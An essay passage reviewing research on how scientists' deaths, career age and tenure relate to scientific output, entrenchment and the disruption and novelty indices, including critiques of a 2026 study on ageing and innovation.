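A scientist who expects to die soon can prepare the field for it, for example by promoting chosen successors, so sudden deaths are a better test than anticipated ones. Of the 452 stars, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness. Papers by non-collaborators increased by 13.7 percent in subfields where the death was anticipated, but by only 2.6 percent, indistinguishable from zero, where it was sudden. The overall increase of 8.6 percent therefore depends heavily on the anticipated deaths.

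The result for highly cited papers is much more reliable. Papers in the top 1 percent by citations increased by 36 percent after sudden deaths and by 40 percent after anticipated ones. Low-impact papers became somewhat scarcer after sudden deaths, which seem to have changed the kind of paper that outsiders wrote more than the number.

Two other checks in the appendix also affect how much confidence to place in the 8.6 percent estimate. With only one comparison subfield for each affected one, instead of about ten, the estimate falls to 5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this to the loss of statistical power. When they combine all of a star's subfields into one, the increase is 28 percent. The published paper describes that result as quite similar to the main one, but it is more than three times as large. The effect has the same direction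 in every version, but its size depends a good deal on how one defines and matches the fields.

The economists considered whether the rise of rivals might have contributed to the stars' deaths through stress. About 14 percent of the stars died of heart attacks, and leaving out the subfields of those stars made the estimated effect slightly larger.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues tested three explanations for why outsiders with useful things to contribute would wait until a star died. They split the subfields at the median of some characteristic and compared the effect of the death in the two halves. They warn that these comparisons show only correlations, because a star's death may be unrelated to a field's prospects across the whole sample but related to them within one of the halves.

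Stars' formal control of grants and journals cannot be the main reason others stayed out of their fields, because very few stars had such control. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Dropping these six from the sample barely changed the results. This evidence does not rule out informal influence, such as anonymous reviews or a word with a department head.

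The economists favour another explanation, that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a dominant researcher. If so, outsiders' output should rise more after the deaths of more eminent stars, and it did. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by an imprecisely estimated 4 percent after the death of a star with fewer. For NIH funding, the figures were 18 and 1 percent. The effect was also larger in subfields where the star had written an above-median share of the papers.

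This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the two halves of each split are treated as independent, the gap between them is a little over two standard errors for funding, about one and a half for citations, and less than one for number of papers. The pattern also does not extend to the most eminent researchers. Among members of the national academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whom the appendix calls "the elite within the elite", the estimated increase was only about 3 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, but one would expect the effect to be largest in this group.

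Azoulay and colleagues did not ask the newcomers why they had not entered the field earlier. They infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge the stars, mainly because the stars lacked formal control over the field and the effect was larger for more eminent stars. Funding could explain some of the same facts, since the effect differs most between well-funded and less well-funded stars. If the NIH gave some of the money freed by a star's death to other people working on the same problems, outsiders could have moved in even if the star had never deterred them. The study does not separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

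Gatekeeping by the star's surviving friends is the third explanation, and it concerns the differences between fields after a death. Azoulay and colleagues tested it mainly on the more highly cited half of the stars, since there was little entry to explain in the other half. Newcomers increased more where the star's collaborators had less power:

- Where few collaborators had written journal editorials, a sign that they might be editors, the increase was 16 percent. Where many had, it was 9 percent.
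- Where relatively few collaborators had served on NIH panels, the increase was 14 percent. Where more had, the estimate was a fall of 8 percent, though with a wide margin of error.
- Where collaborators held a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding, the increase was 19 percent, against 9 percent where they held a larger share.

Close-knit fields were also harder to enter. The increase was 22 percent in subfields whose papers were less similar and 7 percent in those whose papers were more similar. It was also smaller in subfields that mostly cited themselves or whose members often wrote papers together. The economists describe the differences on these three measures as consistent in direction but not statistically significant.

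In the online appendix, the same tests on the less-cited stars gave no such consistent pattern. Two of them reversed it, with entry rising more in the subfields that cited themselves most and in those where the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. With so many splits and such wide margins of error, the gatekeeping result is best treated as suggestive, though one could argue that the friends of a minor star had nothing to guard.

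### Eminence is not the same as age

In the study, papers by non-collaborators rose by 11 percent after the death of a star younger than 61, and by 1 percent after the death of a star aged 61 or older. This is evidence against the view that old scientists hold back new ideas. If the rigidity of old age were the obstacle, the deaths of the oldest stars should have been followed by the largest increases. Perhaps outsiders had already begun entering the fields of scientists near retirement, or perhaps older stars had stopped defending their topics, but the data are not enough to tell which.

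Azoulay and colleagues also measured how up to date each star was, by comparing the age of the references and subject headings in the star's recent papers with those in other people's papers in the subfield. On every measure, newcomers increased more after the death of a star who had been ahead of the subfield than after the death of one who had lagged. On one measure, based on individual subject headings, the increase was 21 percent for stars who had been ahead and 7 percent for those who had lagged.

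Another result fits the idea of stagnation better. The increase was about 14 percent in subfields where activity had been relatively slow in the five years before the death, and 7 percent, which was not statistically significant, in the busier ones. The published paper describes the stars of the most affected subfields as presiding over empires that were losing momentum. The subfields may have slowed down even though their leaders were still up to date. A leader who is neither wrong nor stubborn can still discourage newcomers by being so good that a challenge seems pointless.

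The study also counts papers and does not measure belief, so it cannot show whether any collaborator abandoned the star's ideas, whether any star had resisted a better idea, or whether the newcomers' ideas were better. It therefore supports the part of Planck's principle that is about power, but provides little evidence on whether scientists change their minds. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), which is about how scientists come up with new explanations, cites it as evidence that conservative forces resist the ideas of outsiders. That claim is stronger than the results allow, since most of the stars had no formal means of resisting anyone, and outsiders may have stayed away by choice. The study also provides little direct evidence about a research group in which nobody dies, because the removal of the leader is the only change it examines.

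### Whether science gains

Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about whether science as a whole benefits when a star dies. They found that related authors did not publish more in total afterwards, and concluded that the newcomers' papers probably replaced work they would have done elsewhere. But they tested only scientists who had published in the star's subfields before the death, because including later arrivals would have biased the sample. Most of the gain came from people outside that group. They plausibly moved effort from other topics too, but the test does not show this directly.

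The economists' wording became more careful over time. In a July 2015 draft of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues began the abstract by answering the title's question with "Sort of." Their NBER working paper of the same title (2015) ended its abstract by suggesting that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they leave this out of the abstract and decline to draw policy lessons in the conclusion. Stars presumably did a great deal of good on the way to becoming stars. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage young scientists to take risks, and gatekeeping in a new field may help people build on shared assumptions and methods. Azoulay was less guarded in an interview with Inside Higher Ed, saying that superstars may "overstay their welcome" and that funders and journals should make it easier for new ideas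 to challenge old ones.

Some of the numbers also changed between the working paper and the final version. A summary of the working paper in PBS NewsHour's *Does science advance one funeral at a time, researchers ask* (2016) put the fall in collaborators' output at about 40 percent, roughly double the final 20.7 percent. The rise in non-collaborators' output was about 8 or 9 percent in both.

### Other studies of lost leaders

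The fall in collaborators' output agrees with earlier research. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied what happened to the coauthors of life scientists who died. Inside Higher Ed reports that the coauthors' productivity fell by 5 to 8 percent. It fell more for those who had worked independently on topics close to the star's. That study covered coauthors' work on any subject, while the 20.7 percent fall applies only to work in the star's subfields. The two samples differ, but together the figures suggest that collaborators moved some of their work to other topics instead of just doing less.

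Economists have continued to study how a star's death affects the people close to them. Works listed as citing the 2019 paper on RePEc, an economics research index, include Rajat Khanna's *Aftermath of a tragedy* (2021), on the later productivity of a dead star's coauthors, and his *Passing the torch of knowledge* (2023), on collaborative ties and knowledge creation. Bruno Frey and Anthony Gullo's *Sic transit gloria mundi* (2020) examines what remains of famous economists after their deaths. These works address legacy and the loss of collaborators, while the 2019 paper's most novel claim is about outsiders entering the field.

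*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the 3,076 subfields from the 2019 study to examine the collapse of fields, so it does not test that claim independently. It controls for the deaths of star scientists because the 2019 study had linked them to changes in the subfields. Any error in how the algorithm drew the subfield boundaries would carry over. A stronger test would use deaths in another discipline, with fields defined differently.

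There are good reasons to expect other disciplines to differ. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields structured differently from biomedicine, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields and one laboratory head can matter a great deal. They suggest that in high-energy physics, control of expensive equipment would favour succession by insiders. Change might meet less resistance in the first place in fields such as pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups. The pattern could also differ in companies, which choose research problems partly by market signals.

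The data included only one test of whether the findings hold for big science. It looked at subfields that run many clinical trials, which need large organisations and are the closest thing to big science in biomedicine. Non-collaborators' papers there increased by about 9 percent, similar to elsewhere, but with a wide margin of error. Azoulay told Inside Higher Ed that the findings might extend to other sciences where research is relatively cheap, and that anecdotes at least suggested they did.

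## Output and the timing of best work over a career

When leading life scientists died, outsiders moved into their subfields and wrote highly cited papers there. Research on careers gives little support to the idea that the scientists who died had been past their best. Scientists' average output rises for ten or twenty years and then levels off or slowly falls. Few individual careers follow the average, and in most samples a scientist's most cited paper is as likely to be their last as their first. Where older scientists write fewer celebrated papers, it seems to be mainly because they write fewer papers overall.

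All this is about how much scientists produce and achieve, which is separate from how open they are to new ideas. A scientist could publish good papers for forty years without leaving the framework he was trained in.

### Simonton's career curve

In 1953 the psychologist Harvey Lehman collected the dates of notable works by scientists, composers, artists and writers, and found that their rate of production rose quickly early in life and then slowly declined. The best-known model of this curve is by another psychologist, Dean Keith Simonton, who set it out in *Psychological Review* in 1997. He assumed that creators begin their careers with a fixed stock of potential ideas. They turn this potential into ideas, and the ideas into finished works, and the speed of each step depends on how much material is left. The number of works a year is then

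p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

where *t* is the number of years since the career began, *a* is the rate of having ideas, *b* is the rate of working them out, and c = abm/(b − a), with *m* the initial stock. With Simonton's typical values (a = 0.04, b = 0.05, m = 305), output peaks after about 22 years at five works a year. It is 3.9 works a year in the tenth year and 4.1 in the fortieth, by which time the creator has used a little over half of the stock. If the career could go on for a hundred years, output would fall below one work a year, though nobody has had such a career to compare with the formula.

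The model predicts that someone who starts a career at 35 will peak ten years later than someone who starts at 25, because it counts time from the start of the career. The two rates can also differ by field. According to Nintil, Simonton found that output declines less among scholars such as historians, perhaps because they depend more on accumulated knowledge. The model's weakness is that nobody can observe the initial stock, and a formula with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any average that rises and then falls. It also leaves out the possibility of replenishing the stock by learning a new subject.

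Simonton also found that creators tend to have the most successes in the years when they produce the most work. The share of works that succeed stays roughly constant over a career, so those years usually have the most failures too. Later researchers tested this with citations.

### Professors of different ages in Quebec

In *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008) compared the papers that Quebec professors aged 28 to 70 published between 2000 and 2007. Of roughly 13,600 professors, 6,388 had published at least one paper. The number of papers per professor per year rose steeply with age up to 40 and more slowly up to 50. After that, it stayed at about three among professors who were still publishing, but fell slowly among all professors because a growing share had stopped.

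The gap between those two curves shows how dropouts distort career data. If a university has fifty professors who write four papers a year and fifty who write one, the average is 2.5. If the second fifty stop publishing at age 50, the average among active professors rises to 4, although nobody has become more productive. The average among all professors falls to 2, although the more productive half has not slowed down.

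Gingras and colleagues also warn of a cohort effect. They did not follow the same people over time, so their 65-year-olds and 35-year-olds were different people. Universities had hired many of the older group in the 1960s and 1970s, when there was less competition for posts, and some of them may always have published less.

Following the same people for decades removes this problem but introduces another, because scientists in general publish more than they used to. Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023), in *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, found that Brazilian researchers' annual output had risen by about 0.8 papers per decade. At that rate, a researcher who only kept pace with colleagues for thirty years would end up publishing about 2.4 more papers a year than at the start. Uncorrected counts from single careers therefore make older scientists look more productive than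 they are, while comparisons of people of different ages tend to make them look less productive.

Among Quebec's professors, citations per paper fell with age until about 50 to 55, then rose until 70. But the number of papers that active professors had in the most-cited tenth of their field rose steadily with age. Gingras and colleagues explain that mid-career professors also published many less-cited papers, which lowered their average. The average might have risen after 55 partly because professors with few citations were the first to stop publishing.

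Among the results of Gingras and colleagues, the one on references comes closest to showing entrenchment. Professors cited newer and newer literature up to the age of 40, and from 41 onwards their references got older. Gingras and colleagues suggest that scientists around 40 settle on a basic set of references and follow new publications less actively. The cohort problem affects this result too, since the older professors may have cited old papers all along. A professor of sixty also has thirty years of their own papers to cite, which may raise the age of their references.

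### Few careers look like the average

An accurate average may not describe any individual career. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, studied 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, their output peaked about five years after their first appointment, declined slowly for another five years, and then stayed level.

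For the 1,091 professors with careers of 10 to 25 years, Way and colleagues then fitted two joined straight lines to each person's yearly papers:

f(t) = b + m₁t, up to the year t\*

f(t) = b + m₁t\* + m₂(t − t\*), after it

Here *b* is the starting output, m₁ and m₂ are the slopes before and after the change, and t\* is the year of the change. A career fits the standard story if output rises (m₁ > 0), turns within ten years (t\* < 10), and then falls (m₂ < 0) more slowly than it rose. Only about 20 percent of the professors met all these conditions. Professors' output peaked most often in the fifth year, but it could peak in any year.

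For two-thirds of the professors, the two lines did not fit convincingly better than one straight line, but a real bend can be hard to detect with so few noisy yearly counts. The data also left out professors who had retired or left before 2011. If some of them left because their research had dwindled, the study missed the careers in which output fell most.

Sunahara and colleagues studied longer careers, those of 8,493 Brazilian scientists who held a prestigious national fellowship. They adjusted the scientists' output for the general rise in publishing, smoothed it, and grouped the careers by shape without choosing the shapes in advance. Output had a single peak in 39 percent of careers, the most common pattern, and was still rising in 35 percent. In the rest it stayed level, fell, followed a U shape or had two peaks. Fewer than 5 percent of careers had the early peak that Lehman described.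 Most of the single peaks came about twelve years after the doctorate.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the length of the careers they cover. Output had a single peak in 27 percent of Brazilian careers of 10 to 14 years and in 65 percent of those longer than 24 years. Nearly half of the long single-peaked careers had looked like steady growth in their first fourteen years, so a study that stops early can miss the later decline. Only 9 percent of the senior scientists whose output rose early were still on a rising path later. The Brazilian sample has its own dropout problem, because it includes only people who still held the fellowship in 2017.

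### The best paper falls at random

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) identified the most cited paper of each of 2,887 physicists, counting citations over the ten years after publication. Each physicist had published for at least twenty years, with at least one paper every five years. Their most cited papers usually came in the first twenty years of their careers, which looks like evidence that ability declines.

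To test why physicists' most cited papers tend to come early in their careers, Sinatra and colleagues kept the dates of each physicist's papers and shuffled the citation counts among them. The most cited papers came just as early in the shuffled careers, so the early timing came from when the physicists wrote their papers, not from the quality of the early ones. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, and the same was true in six other disciplines. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

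By this rule, the chance that the best paper is among the first *n* of *N* is *n/N*. If a scientist writes 100 papers in forty years, 60 of them in the first fifteen, the chance that the best one falls in those fifteen years is 60 percent, although they make up only 37.5 percent of the career. The chance of writing the best paper in a given year drops from 4 percent to 1.6 percent after the fifteenth year, even though the scientist's ability has not changed.

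A real decline in quality would push the figure above 60 percent. If each later paper had only half an early paper's chance of being the best, the figure would be 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent. A test for declining quality therefore has to compare the timing of best papers with the timing of all papers, rather than with calendar time.

Sinatra and colleagues also built a model in which a paper's citations are the product of Q, a number specific to the scientist, and *p*, which is luck and is drawn from the same distribution for everyone. By their estimate, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations in ten years, and one with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. They compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and in 95 percent of cases the difference was no larger than random shuffling would produce.

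This is the strongest evidence that the quality of scientists' work does not decline with career age, but Q measures only citations. A physicist's own ideas could get worse while better students, a larger laboratory and a famous name kept citations high, and Q would stay the same. The sample also leaves out people whose careers ended early.

Careers are less uniform than a constant Q suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) confirmed that the top works of scientists, artists and film directors fall at random positions, but found that each person's best works come close together. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found the same clustering in a different citation database. Nintil reports that these streaks last about four years and that 68 percent of scientists have only one. If luck varied independently from paper to paper, the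 best papers would not cluster, so something about scientists or their circumstances does change, but not at a set age.

Nintil cites a 1979 study in which the sociologist Stephen Cole followed a cohort of mathematicians and found no correlation between age and number of papers or citations, even though mathematics has the strongest reputation as a field for the young. Those who published a lot soon after their doctorates were still doing so decades later.

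### Tenure and the exception to the rule

The main recent challenge to the random rule concerns professors in the American tenure system, who must win a permanent post within a few years or leave. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 academics who gained tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Output rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure, whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after the doctorate. This suggests that the fifth-year peak among computer scientists is due more to the terms of employment than to age.

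After tenure, output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but stayed high in laboratory fields, where professors have grants, students and postdocs. Professors in every discipline published fewer papers on the topics they had worked on before tenure, but those in laboratory fields made up the difference with papers on new topics.

Tripodi and colleagues found that professors' most cited papers tended to come before tenure rather than at random points in their careers. Professors' papers were also more likely to be in the top 5 percent by citations for their year and subfield if they came before tenure. Among researchers outside the tenure track, the best paper did fall at random. Tripodi and colleagues interpret the pattern as consistent with the idea that the threat of dismissal brings out people's best work. They also found that work after tenure was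 on average more novel, which might mean that professors were taking more risks.

Selection could produce much the same result, because people with a highly cited early paper are more likely to get tenure. Suppose that 50 of 100 assistant professors would do their best work before the tenure decision and 50 after it. If a committee promotes all of the first group and half of the second, two-thirds of the 75 tenured professors will have done their best work before tenure, even though nobody's ability or effort changed. Tripodi and colleagues acknowledge that professors on the tenure track are a selected group and that their results are correlations. Incentives and selection may both contribute, and neither explanation requires scientists to get worse with age.

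### Nobel Prizes and the age of great achievement

We may not learn much from typical papers about great discoveries, which matter most for changes of theory. Nobel Prizes provide a long record of such discoveries. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that the age at which laureates do their prize-winning work varies much more over time than between fields. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), the study covered all 525 prizes given in physics, chemistry and medicine between 1901 and 2008.

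The average age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work differs little between fields. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* gives 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine. These ages have risen over time. *Scientists are doing their most creative work later in life* (2011), a press summary, reports that since 1960 most chemistry prizes have gone to work done after the laureate turned 40. Nintil cites an average age of 44 for prize-winning work done since 1995.

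Nobel records understate late achievement, because the committee does not award prizes posthumously and laureates wait an average of about 17 years after their discovery. With that wait, a scientist who made a great discovery at 70 would have to live to 87 to receive the prize.

The same delay partly explains an apparent exception to the random rule. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that the prize-winning paper tends to come early in a laureate's sequence of papers, while the other three most cited papers fall at random. But the study included only papers that laureates published before winning. Because the prize usually comes many years after the work, the prize-winning paper is very unlikely to be among the last of these, so some of the early timing results from the method.

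### The burden of knowledge

Jones and Weinberg found that changes in age within each field closely followed changes in how long scientists trained and in how much of the prize-winning work was theoretical. Jones had already proposed a reason for the longer training, which he called the burden of knowledge. As science accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Scientists can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly, or working in larger teams that divide the knowledge.

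Longer study shortens scientists' productive careers unless they also stay productive to a later age. A scientist who starts independent work at 31 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 34 working years instead of 40, a loss of 15 percent. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, describes Jones's conclusion about long-run economic growth as pessimistic.

The age at which scientists start has risen. Among researchers with PhDs, the average age at a first major NIH grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to figures that Gingras and colleagues cite. The burden of knowledge is one possible cause, but universities and funders can also delay young scientists by preferring applicants with longer records. Nintil found that first-time applicants of any age, some of them over 55, were less successful than established ones, which suggests that part of the delay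 comes from learning to write grant proposals.

The history of physics provides better evidence for Jones's idea. Jones and Weinberg found that the age at which scientists did their best work changed especially sharply in physics, and that the change coincided with the emergence of quantum mechanics, when very young theorists did much of the great work. Nintil suggests that the young did well because theory requires less accumulated knowledge than experiment, and because older physicists lost the advantage of experience when the rules they had learned stopped working. The burden of knowledge therefore seems to depend on how much of the old knowledge is still useful. Quantum theory made some of it less useful, which helped newcomers even if their elders were as able as before.

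## How novelty and disruption change with career age

The largest study of the subject, published in *Science* in May 2026, found that as scientists' careers go on, they cite older literature and their papers become less likely to displace earlier work. It also found that their papers become more novel, in the sense of linking ideas that nobody had linked before. Citation counts, which showed no decline in the quality of scientists' work over a career, would miss these changes. But critics doubt that the displacement index measures innovation at all, and other researchers have found that novelty falls over a career. The evidence that scientists cite older literature is stronger, and it suggests mild entrenchment.

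### How citation studies measure disruption and novelty

The disruption index, which Azoulay and colleagues used to classify the papers that appeared after a star's death, combines three counts of later papers:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

where n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

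Suppose that 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only its references. Then D = (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. The rationale is that scientists who cite a paper without its references no longer need the earlier work. If most of the papers that cite a paper also cite its references, its score is negative.

The count n_k can change the score a great deal. If the reference list includes a famous work, so that 920 later papers cite only the references, D falls from 0.4 to 40/1,000, or 0.04, even though the same 80 papers cite the paper in the same way. A paper with no references scores 1 once anyone cites it, because n_j and n_k are both zero.

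Novelty depends on the paper's own reference list, so researchers can calculate it on the day of publication. For each pair of journals in the list, they compute

z = (O − μ) / σ

where O is the number of times earlier papers had cited the two journals together, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number in simulated literatures. To make these, a computer repeatedly swaps citations at random while each paper keeps its number of references and citations. If earlier papers cited a chemistry journal and an economics journal together 20 times, and the simulations give a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then z = −3, which marks an unusual pairing. The paper's score is the median z over all its pairs, and a low score means high novelty. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, use this version.

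A paper can also be novel in one way and conventional in another. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unusual combinations of concepts within a field from unusual combinations of sources across fields. In 261,452 papers by solo American authors, women's papers scored higher on sources and men's on concepts. Measuring only one kind would have made one sex look more innovative overall, and comparisons between young and old scientists carry the same risk.

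### Twelve million careers

In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (2026), Cui, Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans analysed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to Steimer (2026). Steimer's article, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, is an account from the University of Chicago, where Evans is a sociologist.

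The study found that novelty rises with career age and disruption falls. To follow the same people over a long period, the researchers selected 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more. These scientists' chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply with career age in all seven broad fields examined. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026), who reject the study's conclusions, put that chance at about 25 percent for early-career researchers.

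Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing people are "creative differently", because they know more things and so tend to recombine them. This could explain why earlier research on age and creativity gave mixed results, since older scientists would look more creative in studies that measure new combinations, and younger ones in studies that measure the displacement of existing ideas.

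References changed more gradually. For each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the works they cited rose by about a month, which Cui and colleagues call the nostalgia effect. Over forty years, that adds a little more than three years. If a scientist never read anything new after their first paper, the average would rise by twelve months every year, so most scientists evidently replace most of what they cite as they go along. Evans told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", which is a much stronger claim than a rise of a month a year would justify.

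The work that a scientist cites most over a whole career typically dates from about two years before the scientist's own first paper. This is partly because a paper that exists when a forty-year career starts can be cited throughout it, while one published halfway through can be cited for only twenty years. But availability does not explain why the most-cited work is so seldom much older, since a paper published fifteen years before the scientist's first was available for just as long. Scientists seem to hold on to what was new when they entered the field.

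Cui and colleagues also examined whether older scientists influence what younger ones cite. They studied citation patterns within research groups and compared the references in preprints with those in the published versions. Pittwire reports that older researchers led younger colleagues to cite older work, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers. If so, a young scientist's reference list partly reflects the preferences of senior people, and the published figures understate how much young and old scientists would differ if they worked independently.

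### What changed from the 2022 preprint

The main analysis in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the study, covers about 1.1 million scientists who had published for at least twenty years and written at least ten papers. The average age of their references rose from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career, and the share of references at least ten years old rose from 25 to 40 percent.

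The rate varied considerably between fields. The last two columns below convert the preprint's estimates into months and forty-year totals.

| Field | Baseline reference age (years) | Rise per career year (months) | Rise over forty years (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Chemistry | 8.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Computer science | 7.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Biology | 8.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
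| Medicine | 8.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Mathematicians cite the oldest work, and the age of their references rises fastest. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues explain that methods of proof change less than methods in other fields, so old papers keep their value. This is a reason not to treat reference age as a direct measure of entrenchment, since a mathematician who cites a theorem from 1970 may have no better one to cite.

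Scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years shifted toward older references more quickly than those whose most cited paper came after twenty years. As they got older, scientists also repeated more of their own topics from year to year and covered fewer of the topics that were currently popular in their fields. But popular topics are not always better, and a specialist may be right to ignore them.

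The preprint claimed that older scientists criticise younger ones. Cui, Wu and Evans used a neural network to sort citations by purpose, based on the surrounding text. They counted citations in the "compare or contrast" category, about 8 percent of the total, as critical. The share of a scientist's papers with at least one critical citation rose by roughly 15 percent over thirty years. Critical citations also went from older authors to younger ones more often than they did after random reshuffling.

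Both parts of this claim have weaknesses. A chemist who compares a measurement with somebody else's is not necessarily criticising anyone. And if career age is measured when each paper appeared, the comparison is skewed towards older critics, because a paper always predates its critics. Suppose two scientists start in the same year, one publishes a paper ten years into his career, and the other criticises it eight years later. The critic would count as eight years older. The reshuffled citations showed no skew in either direction, which suggests that the reshuffling did not keep each cited paper earlier than the papers citing it.

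The results on reference age, early favourites and falling disruption all reappear in the 2026 article. The work on criticism seems to have survived in some form too, since Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* lists how critically scientists received new research among the things the team analysed. The data page of Cui and colleagues describes a stricter approach to identifying criticism than the preprint's. Two trained annotators labelled 20,000 passages, marking a citation as critical only if it challenged or questioned the cited work, or expressed a different view. When two senior scientists checked 100 of the passages, they agreed with 89 percent of the labels. The preprint's figure of 15 percent uses the looser category, so it should not be treated as the published result.

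The published article also adds the finding on novelty, which the preprint's abstract does not mention, and evidence from natural experiments such as changes in retirement rules. In 2022 the team wrote that they could not identify causes.

Both versions extend the argument from individuals to fields. In the preprint, fields with a larger share of scientists twenty or more years into their careers replaced their topics more slowly. Past changes in a field's age predicted later changes in topic turnover much better than the other way round. That makes it less likely that fields aged simply because young scientists avoided dull ones, but a third factor, such as a fall in funding, could still have aged a field first and slowed its turnover later.

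### Beginners and new ideas

Other researchers have looked for the same difference between young and old scientists without following individual careers. Packalen and Bhattacharya, for example, found that young biomedical researchers build on recent ideas somewhat more often than older ones.

Kamal and Baten studied beginners' role in research teams using more than 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020. They classed an author as a beginner in the year of their first publication, early-career for the next ten years, and senior after that. The larger the share of beginners on a team, the more disruptive its papers. This held in every decade and in all 19 broad disciplines, and the relation was especially strong in large teams, which usually write less disruptive papers than small ones.

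The relation was weak, however. The correlation between the share of beginners and a paper's disruption rank was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. For the share of senior authors, the correlation was −0.08. In samples of this size even tiny correlations are statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to how much beginners matter.

Kamal and Baten contradict the 2026 study by Cui and colleagues on novelty. They found that teams with more beginners combined sources in more unusual ways, and that teams with more senior authors did so in more conventional ways. Both studies measured novelty by how far a paper's references depart from usual citation patterns, so different definitions probably do not explain the whole disagreement. The results may differ because Kamal and Baten compared teams, while Cui and colleagues tracked scientists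 as they aged. A person's papers might become more novel over forty years even if teams of beginners scored higher still. Until someone analyses both patterns in the same data, it is unsafe to say that novelty rises with age.

Kamal and Baten also found that beginners cited work that was less popular, but they found no systematic link between the share of beginners on a team and the age of its paper's references. Beginners' most disruptive papers came when they worked with early-career colleagues, whereas in Packalen and Bhattacharya's data young researchers were most likely to take up recent techniques when the last author was experienced. The two results can both be true, because a paper that uses a recent technique need not be one that later authors cite without also citing its references.

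Data errors could produce some of the beginners' advantage. If software fails to match an experienced author to earlier papers, perhaps because a name is misspelt, that author appears as a beginner. Records with faulty names may also have incomplete reference lists, and a paper with missing references tends to get a higher disruption score. Kamal and Baten removed implausible authors and records without a score, but that would not remove a paper with only half its references recorded.

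### The case against the disruption index

Larrègue and Gingras published their criticism in June 2026, after the *Science* article had received wide press coverage. They object to calling the change in citing habits with age a decline in innovation. Gingras does not deny the change itself, since he also led the study of Quebec professors that found their references getting older after age 40.

They argue that scientists cite for many reasons, including persuasion and habit, and that there is no accepted theory of why scientists cite one paper and not another. Citing a paper without its references therefore does not show that the paper's ideas replaced older ones. They say the index records a bibliographic shift, and that refining it further would be like building a better hygrometer to measure temperature.

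A paper can get a positive disruption score (D) from only a few citations. If two later papers cite a work alone and one cites it with a reference, D = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Those three citations don't show that the work is a breakthrough, yet Cui and colleagues write in their supplement that the index can represent a Kuhnian paradigm shift. The example assumes that no later paper cites only the references, which is unlikely for most real papers. Any such papers would bring the score closer to zero but would not make it negative, and Cui and colleagues compared countries by their share of papers with a positive score.

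Small numbers of citations also produce extreme scores. With three citing papers and n_k at zero, the only possible values are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. Averaging over millions of papers cancels this out only if rarely cited papers are spread evenly over careers. They may not be, since Kamal and Baten found that teams with more beginners receive fewer citations.

The comparison between countries is the most effective part of the critique. Cui and colleagues wrote that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Larrègue and Gingras replotted the team's own public data for 2010 and labelled the countries that the published figure had left unnamed:

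| Country | Share of papers with a positive disruption score | Rank | Average career age of authors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 1 | 5.2 |
| Nigeria | 56% | 2 | 5.5 |
| India | 34.3% | 26 | not given |
| China | 26.9% | 66 | 5.4 |

Iraqi and Nigerian scientists had twice the Chinese share of "disruptive" papers at practically the same average career age. Larrègue and Gingras consider three explanations:

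- Scientists in Iraq and Nigeria make breakthroughs at a very high rate, which they assume Cui and colleagues do not believe.
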